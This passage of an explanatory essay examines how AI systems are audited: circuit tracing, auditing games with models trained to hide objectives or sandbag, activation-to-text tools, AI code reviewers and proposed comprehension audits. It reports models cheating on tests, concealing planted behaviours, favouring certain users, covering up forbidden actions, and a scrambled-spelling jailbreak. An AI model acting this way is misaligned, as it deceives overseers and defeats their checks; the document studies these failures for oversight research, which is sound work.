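The software could also enforce the division by giving each subtask to a separate agent that receives only the previous subtask's result. An agent that received only a list of ended contracts could not depend on anything else in the file. It also could not notice that Harlow's date was wrong, so a reviewer would need to check the list before the second agent cancelled any payments. None of these studies tested whether reviewers find more defects in transcripts divided this way.

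## Auditing model internals

The language model Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights. At one weight a second, an auditor would need about 9,700 years of full-time work to read them all. Reading a large training dataset would take even longer, but the auditor would learn almost nothing from reading the weights. Someone who reads that a weight is 0.0173 can't tell what it is for, or whether 0.0174 would have been a defect. The constant in *Quake III Arena* was obscure in the same way, but a programmer could check it with a derivation. The weights have no such derivation, because training adjusted them little by little until the model's predictions were good.

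A trained network is therefore too long, too interconnected and too obscure. Before auditors can divide the work, someone has to find meaningful parts of it to assign.

### From weights to circuits

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. It uses weights to compute each layer's activations from the previous layer's. The weights stay the same while the activations change with the text. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and becomes active if the total is high enough.

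Early researchers who tried to read networks one neuron at a time, by collecting the inputs that activate each neuron, often found that these inputs had nothing in common. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

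Suppose a network has two neurons for three concepts, and training arrives at these activations:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, a later layer can multiply each neuron's activation by the number in that concept's row, add the two results, and ignore totals below zero. A text about dogs gives a total of 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others, so the layer correctly detects only dogs. A text about dogs and tax gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the layer still detects both concepts, though more weakly, with totals of about 0.5 each. If all three concepts appear together, the activations cancel out and the layer detects none of them. The scheme works as long as the concepts seldom appear together. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives the same condition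 for superposition in general. But a reviewer who looked only at neuron 1 would find it involved with dogs, tax and snow, and could not describe its function in a sentence.

Many researchers therefore look for features, such as the whole row for tax, instead of single neurons. They then look for circuits, the ways features combine to produce an output.

### Tracing one token

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic look for the circuit behind a single token of output. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. In one example, they gave the small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG".

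The procedure starts with a replacement model. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each token. To build the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks using features. The training penalised both inaccurate output and having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

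To test this approach, the researchers replaced the small model's neurons with the features. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only 50 percent of the time. They therefore corrected the replacement for each prompt they studied, by adding back whatever the features failed to reproduce and fixing the attention at its original values. The corrected version's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

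Next, they draw an attribution graph, a map of what influenced what. It has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each likely output, and each piece of unexplained error. The connection from one feature to another has the strength

effect = activity of the first feature × weight between the two

With attention fixed, the effects on a feature simply add up. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections.

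A program then prunes the graph by removing the parts that had little influence on the output. The pruned graph usually has a tenth of the original nodes and still explains about 80 percent of the behaviour that the full graph explained. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report results for four levels of pruning. Completeness is roughly the share of the important inputs that the remaining features account for.

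| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (the default) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Researchers then work by hand, labeling each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and grouping features that play the same role. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groups they needed. The finished diagram has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their initials to "DAG".

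The diagram is still only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers reverse the activity of a group of features in that model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the diagram shows one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 for the last digit and kept the tens. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The diagram correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

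More systematic tests gave similar results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The tests of individual diagrams were also fairly lenient, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the most effect.

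### What the graph leaves out

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for making these graphs, says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. They don't show why attention moved information from one token to another, which is a large omission. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph shows that the model answered B because a feature marked B as the correct option. It doesn't show the interesting step, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct.

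Graphs also show only active features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a reviewer needs to know why those features were inactive. The reviewer has to suspect them before looking, because tens of millions of other features are inactive too.

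Unexplained error may be the most serious gap for an auditor. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. They could not trace the refusal to its source because almost every node on the scrambled words represented unexplained error. The second network had learned its features from ordinary text and reproduced the model poorly on text this strange. Attackers are likely to write strange prompts, so the method may fail on the inputs an auditor most needs to understand.

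### Comparing the work with code review

Ameisen and colleagues write that even pruned graphs take considerable time and effort to understand. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the 55 nodes in a default-size graph, and no time on the connections, would need 110 minutes, long enough to review about 370 lines of code at 200 lines an hour. The graph explains 70 percent of one token. Reviewing a graph for every token in a 460-token answer, or about 350 words, would take 840 hours, or five months of full-time work.

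Most tokens are of little interest, so a sensible auditor would trace only some of them. But to choose which ones, the auditor must already suspect something, just as someone picking out a few steps of a long transcript must.

The code reviewer also learns more, because reading the function `elapsed` in the session program shows what it will return for any two times, including times nobody has tried. The graph for "DAG" covers only one prompt, and a graph for a different acronym may contain different features. Ameisen and colleagues note that grouping features by hand makes it difficult to study how well a mechanism generalizes across prompts. Someone who reads a few such graphs has therefore covered the equivalent of a few runs of a program, not its source code.

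### Looking for modules

Step 4 of the argument about AI audits requires parts that a reviewer can each judge by reading that part and short descriptions of the others. Parnas pointed out that a program's modules might leave no trace in its machine instructions. Programmers can always go back to the source code to find the modules, but a trained network has no source code.

Layers make poor modules, although they are an obvious way to divide a model. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that all later layers can read. Parnas objected to the shared tables in his example for the same reason.

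Features are more promising. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers need features they can interpret independently so that they don't have to think about all of them at once, which is also the purpose of information hiding. A feature's label then acts as its interface. If the label "say 'during'" is faithful, its feature should be active whenever the model is about to produce that word. But the researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. They also grouped a feature under Michael Jordan that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature against every possible sum, they found that they had mislabelled many features after looking only at examples. They had thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any total ending in 5.

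An interface must also cover everything that other parts rely on. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so practically all of them have some connection to one another. Many of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together in ordinary text, so they have no effect there. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference and filter it out by giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. The remaining connections are much easier to interpret.

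But an auditor should be wary of ignoring the feature pairs that the filter removes. The phrase that triggers a backdoor isn't ordinary text, and it might activate two features together for the first time. The filter also handles suppression poorly, because if one feature always silences another, the two are never active together.

Addition provides the best evidence in *Circuit Tracing* that a network can contain something like modules. Reversing the features for the last digit left the path for approximate size mostly intact, and vice versa. Each path contributes a short result, such as "ends in 5" or "about 92". When the researchers considered only features active in sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections made sense. They ran all 10,000 such sums, but nobody can run every prompt that might reveal a hidden loyalty, so an auditor wouldn't know whether the parts stayed separate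 on untested prompts.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Circuit tracing starts from an output that someone wants to explain, but an auditor often has to find a problem that nobody has noticed. Researchers test this ability with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores answers and to conceal this objective, which three of four teams found. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the players had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and could not do so from the models' outputs alone.

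The second game suggests that auditors sometimes need more than a model's outputs. But four teams are too few to establish which tools affected the results of the first game, and people who already know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play as many times as necessary without remembering the answer.

Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. The researchers then gave every model either weaker or stronger training against confessing its behaviour. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

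The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. In most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | Gives the model many pieces of raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
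| User sampling | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful tools examine only what the model writes. For each, a second AI model produced a wide variety of prompts. Without those prompts, the tools did no better than plain chat.

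Tools that used the internals were less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five of them. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and on these models the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Honesty steering often caused models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

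Access to internals did help in some cases. One model argued against regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into features. The autoencoder helped because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs with text completion and 15 with prefilling, neither of which uses internals.

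Some clues were traces of the training data. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

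An agent can also fail to use the right evidence after a tool finds it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Success on AuditBench may overstate what an audit would achieve, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a behaviour with a small amount of extra training may leave clearer traces than a flaw that developed gradually. However, they used a fairly small model as the investigator, and a more capable one might make better use of the internal tools' output.

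The models that were hardest to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The agent succeeded with them 22.2 percent of the time, averaged over all the tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the four kinds is most like a future model that develops a flaw on its own.

### Translating activity into words

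Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team was no longer concentrating on fully understanding how networks work. It now gives priority to research likely to help with safety within 18 months, and to basic research that describes what models do at other levels of detail. Anthropic increasingly needed practical tools for catching and explaining misaligned behaviour. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what led to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations directly.

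Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. An influential example cited in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested.

Some of the new tools turn activations into text. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers trained the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

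They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, though it had not said so. Other methods supported these findings. On a benchmark that required finding the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the method did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

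A reviewer can read such a description in seconds, while an attribution graph takes hours. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. In principle, the two copies could develop a code in which a false sentence reliably stood for a certain pattern of activity, which would mislead the reader even though the reconstruction was excellent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main cases by other means. An auditor would have to do the same for any description that affected the verdict.

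A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts represented at each layer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that noise from some tokens distorted its results. Their improved version mostly discards the noisy cases and filters out words that don't belong. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### The case for complete explanations

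If a translation mentions a plan to deceive the user, an auditor has something to investigate, but if none does, the model may be honest, the tool may have missed the plan, or the auditor may not have tried the prompt that would trigger it. A complete explanation of the model could settle which is true, so it would be closer to what an audit needs than any list of problems found. Like source code, it would apply to prompts that nobody has tried, so it could show that a model has no circuit that responds to a secret phrase.

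For years the main obstacle was that researchers had to study an imperfect copy of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated what happens when a sparse autoencoder stands in for the activations at a single layer. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that this conversion into computing power is difficult. The loss doesn't affect users, who still get the original model, but an explanation of the copy leaves out whatever the lost performance depended on. The technical primer describes another approach, designing networks that discourage superposition, but any resulting loss in performance would affect users.

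Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neither is necessary because researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed to have a clear meaning. After a few architectural improvements like those later designers made to help networks learn, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. The improved model was no larger and learned from the same data, which suggests a more readable network doesn't have to perform worse.

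Language models also look more readable than they did. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. From a preliminary check of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. This estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions may have developed from a single function. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

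Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how much weak activity the researcher ignores and on what counts as one job. Even if they are right, a label for every neuron would be only a start. In a model with a million neurons, the unexplained 3 percent would be 30,000 neurons. At ten seconds each, a reviewer could read a million labels in about 2,800 hours. The reviewer would still have to work out how the neurons combine, and there are 500 billion possible pairs.

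*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, raises the question of which texts Goodfire used. It cites a second Goodfire post, which reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model increased prediction error by only 2.9 percent. That average could hide large errors on rare inputs. The reply suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt.

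It also proposes judging any explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This standard would be a good answer to *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026), which argues that interpretability researchers mistake statistical artefacts for real things. An auditor doesn't need to decide whether a feature is real in some deeper sense if its label correctly predicts what the model will do with a new prompt.

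## Handing the reading to an AI reviewer

An auditor with a million neuron labels or a thousand long transcripts to check will probably give them to an AI reviewer and read its report instead. Programmers already do this on a large scale, because AI now writes code faster than people can read it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

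### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company gave its engineers a year to double, with the help of AI, the number of pull requests each of them completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

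The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. An AI reviewer took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

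The number of pull requests tripled, and these shares imply that the number with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, so people did not review less in total. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number of changes they approved without comment.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers did not open an unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and failures. Developers don't fix defects they haven't noticed yet, so these records can't show how many defects the silent approvals let through.

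### Human comments on AI-written code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied open-source projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of 9,616 AI-written pull requests and 30.8 percent of 5,574 human-written ones, so there was little sign that they comment less on AI-written changes because they take them less seriously.

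On AI-written changes, 26 percent of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2 percent on human-written changes. Someone who tells an agent to fix a test has taken part in the review but may not have read the code. The remaining comments don't prove close reading either, since Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category as detailed criticism.

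In a wider set of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, 61 percent had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues point out that people may have read some of these without leaving a comment.

### What falling comment rates show

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source repositories, mostly belonging to AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were writing much code, with the nine months to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183 percent. Human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. In June 2026 the rate was 46 percent of its early 2024 level for pull requests with no detected use of AI, and 36 percent for those with detected use.

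It would be easy to conclude that reviewers now pay half as much attention. But comments per line can fall because there are fewer comments or because there are more lines, and the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues published make it possible to separate the two. These are the figures for pull requests that a person reviewed and that had no detected use of AI:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
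|---|---|---|
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Lines changed per pull request | 366 | 603 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per pull request, and the average pull request grew by 65 percent. Most of the fall in comments per line therefore came from longer pull requests. The line counts include generated files and code copied from elsewhere, which reviewers may reasonably skip.

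The figures show that visible human discussion has not kept up with the amount of code, but not that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects. An AI reviewer may have dealt with the minor points before a person saw the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some teams have adapted by asking code authors to run an AI review first. The code may also have more or fewer defects than it used to. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as a reason to investigate, and add that steady figures wouldn't prove that anyone understood the code.

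The share of pull requests that got any human review stayed near 80 percent where no AI use was detected. It fell most for accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half to 20 percent. Among repositories active throughout the study, however, the June 2026 figure for these accounts was 44 percent, so much of that fall reflects a change in which repositories were in the data.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

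By late 2025, an AI reviewer was reading every pull request inside OpenAI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how it was built. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. One would expect this with delocalized defects such as swapped arguments.

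They also tested how many tokens the reviewer needs. They took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, then had a newer one review the same code with different token limits. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. But its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as the limit was lowered. A company that cut review tokens to save money would therefore weaken its review most on AI-written code, which was a growing share of its output.

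Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't measure how well the reviewer finds problems that people miss, because it includes only known problems. Suppose a program has 100 serious defects and people know of 40. If the reviewer finds 36 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60, it scores 90 percent on the test, but its effectiveness is 42 percent. With a larger budget it might find 30 of the unknown defects, and the score wouldn't change. Someone would have to check each new report by hand to learn whether it was right.

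OpenAI also chose to let the reviewer miss some defects in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments for which this quantity is as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 20 percent chance of being right and would then save ten hours of work, while a false alarm does half an hour's worth of harm. If checking the comment takes an hour, its expected value is 2 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 hours, and the reviewer should make it. If checking takes two hours, the expected value is −0.4 hours, and the reviewer should leave it out. Delocalized defects tend to take longer to check, so a reviewer that comments only when the expected value is positive will omit them more often than equally serious local ones. An auditor,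 for whom a missed defect may do far more than ten hours' worth of harm, should accept more false alarms, and the reviewer's instructions can be changed to allow this.

Checking an AI reviewer's comments can be slow. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled several comments on her own code that seemed wrong until an hour of digging showed that the AI was right. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to judge the AI's comments, and they found this hard because the code wasn't theirs.

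OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 53 percent of the reviewer's comments. AI reviewers had less influence in the 300 open-source projects that Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. Across 278,790 review conversations, developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5 percent of those from people. More than 85 percent of the conversations that an AI reviewer started got no reply. The two studies counted different things, and neither could count the defects that the AI reviewers failed to mention.

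### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

The model that reviews OpenAI's code also writes much of it, so the same misunderstanding that leads it to make a mistake may lead it to approve that mistake in review. Trębacz and colleagues looked for this by comparing how often developers acted on the model's comments. Developers acted on 46 percent of comments when the model had written the change entirely by itself and 53 percent when a human had written it. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But a mistake that the model misses produces no comment, so it affects neither percentage.

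*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on this problem, each using five functions with one planted bug per function. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as forgetting the leap-year rule for century years, Claude found every bug in every run, in code written by a model of the same family. When spotting the bug required unstated knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the function. In one case the AI reviewer reported a plausible concern instead of the real fault.

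Four models from three families gave the same range. A second model may not share the first one's tendencies, but it lacks the same information about the company's unwritten rules. *Level Up!* also lists this missing information among the causes of wrong feedback from AI reviewers. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but the pattern is a reason for caution when auditing an unfamiliar artifact with a panel of models.

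### Filters, summaries and pointers

An AI reviewer can help a person in at least three ways, and the person can catch different errors in each. Take the agent that misread 04/07/2026 as 7 April and stopped a supplier's payments.

| What the AI reviewer does | What it might report about this agent | What the person can catch | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters: chooses what the person reads | Nothing, because the run looked normal | Harmless items in the selection | Defects in everything left out |
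| Summarises | "Cancelled payments to suppliers whose contracts had ended" | Contradictions within the summary, or with facts the person knows | Omissions and errors that sound reasonable |
| Points to evidence | "Step 12 says 7 April, but step 3 says dates are day/month/year" | Claims that the evidence doesn't support | Defects it doesn't mention |

The pointer is the most useful of these, because the person can compare two steps in a minute without reading the others. But when a reviewer correctly finds that something is missing, it has nothing to point to. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code, which they said human reviewers wouldn't do. One thought the AI was right that a check was missing, but couldn't be certain without reading all the code, because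 the check might have been somewhere else.

An approval has the same weakness, since "there are no serious defects here" is a claim about everything the AI read. OpenAI's reviewer points to particular lines when it comments, but it commented on only 36 percent of the changes that a related agent had written alone. If people treat the lack of comments on the other 64 percent as approval, they will never see any defects in those changes.

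The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the changes the AI reviewer passed. If they read 300 and found no defects, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 percent on the defect rate, at 95 percent confidence. For a company with 64,000 passed changes, that would still allow up to 640 defective ones, even if the readers caught every defect in the sample.

### Over-reliance on AI reports

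Readers also notice less outside a report once they have seen it. In an experiment with 29 developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared people who reviewed programs unaided with those who started from a ChatGPT review. The unaided reviewers commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those with the AI's review mostly looked at the places it flagged and found no more of the serious problems. They found more minor ones, according to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), but they saved no time and were no more confident in the result.

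Today's models would probably find more of the serious problems themselves, but the narrowing of attention could still do harm. If five people begin with the same AI report, they may all search the same places, and a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of problems, based on their lists, will be too low. It would be safer for people to read a part and write down their findings before they see the AI's.

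For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they check the work of AI agents. Many took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done or skimming its summary of the changes. Some trusted agents most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature written in the programming language Go, which they had first heard of only a month earlier, and said that every line "looked legit". Another asked two agents the same question and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is little protection if both agents lack the same knowledge.

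Trust can also change what people look for. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eye movements and found that 12 participants (37.5 percent) used different standards for code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logic errors from it, and one test manager gave such code little attention unless there was time to spare. Those who trusted it less checked the logic more closely. An auditor's prior opinion of the AI could therefore determine which defects the audit finds.

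Trębacz had already seen people at OpenAI start to treat the AI reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe to release. The company tracks how many problems get past the reviewer and says the effect is small so far.

### The same auditor with different reading matter

A person who reads only an AI's verdict may not know how much it depends on the setup. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this with Petri, a tool for automated audits of AI models. One model, the auditor, invents situations that might tempt a second model, the target, to misbehave. Other models then score the result from 1 to 10. In one set of audits, the target was given impossible programming tasks, and the score measured how much it cheated.

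The researchers ran each audit about 20 times with nothing extra, with an open-source program as inspiration, and with transcripts of the target taking an existing test for cheating.

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | With a program | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
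| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the last row, the same auditor could have reported that the same model almost never cheats or that it cheats at almost every opportunity. The transcripts explain little of the difference. Most of the increase appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper describing the test, which probably gave it ideas for tempting the target. When Slater and colleagues used another team's description of cheating, the transcripts no longer raised the scores their judges gave. For two other kinds of misbehaviour, neither the transcripts nor an abstract had a consistent effect.

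It isn't clear which score is closest to the truth. The program may have made the auditor less inventive, or it may have made the situation realistic enough that the target behaved more as it would in real use. AI reviewers of code may be less sensitive to the setup, because they read a finished artifact while Petri's auditors provoke behaviour. But anyone who relies on an automated audit should still ask for results from several setups and more than one auditor.

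### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. In their "comprehension audit", independent auditors inside an AI company select a piece of work, such as a new dataset, a change to how a model is trained, or an experiment and its conclusions. They choose some pieces at random and others because of warning signs, such as a jump in output with few review comments. The auditors study the work, using AI if they like, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes.

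The contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to answer questions. At least one contributor must be able to explain each important aspect of the work. They must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably, so the audit covers only how people made the model.

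There are three grades:

- **Pass:** the contributors understand every part examined well enough, perhaps with minor gaps.
- **Conditional pass:** they have a gap in a less critical part, or lost knowledge when a colleague left, and must fix it by a deadline.
- **Failure:** they don't understand something important, or show a general pattern of poor understanding.

After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of every system that depends on the work until the contributors can show that they understand the work. If a group fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. To discourage people from hiding gaps in their understanding, the company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

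In an invented example, a team has built a program that runs many experiments and passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader describes the design well and says that the program ignores any run that stops early. A colleague who is asked to show this in the code finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one has. The team fails, even though a person reviewed every pull request.

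In a second example, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result, reports only the second run and can't justify leaving out the first. The audit measures whether people understand the work, even if the work is wrong. The team passes because the engineer knows what was done and what remains unexplained.

If 25 percent of pieces of work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of including a failure. If only 5 percent would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. A modest number of random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but will probably miss a single badly understood piece among hundreds. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take about 150 hours of the company's time.

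Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections. Contributors might cram before the meeting, so the auditors give little notice and ask follow-up questions. Auditors might go easy on a company that pays them, and a law that requires audits and stops companies from choosing their own auditors would be one strong protection. Staff might take the blame for systems they can't control, so the questions cover only what people can reasonably know. Competition might lead companies to weaken the process, and Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be outside rules that hold all of them to the same standards.

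A harder problem is that nobody has tried it. If a trial found no gaps, we couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. The auditors also face the difficulty they are investigating, because they have to understand a large piece of work well enough to recognise a wrong answer. A team could also explain its design perfectly without knowing that an AI agent had added three harmful lines.

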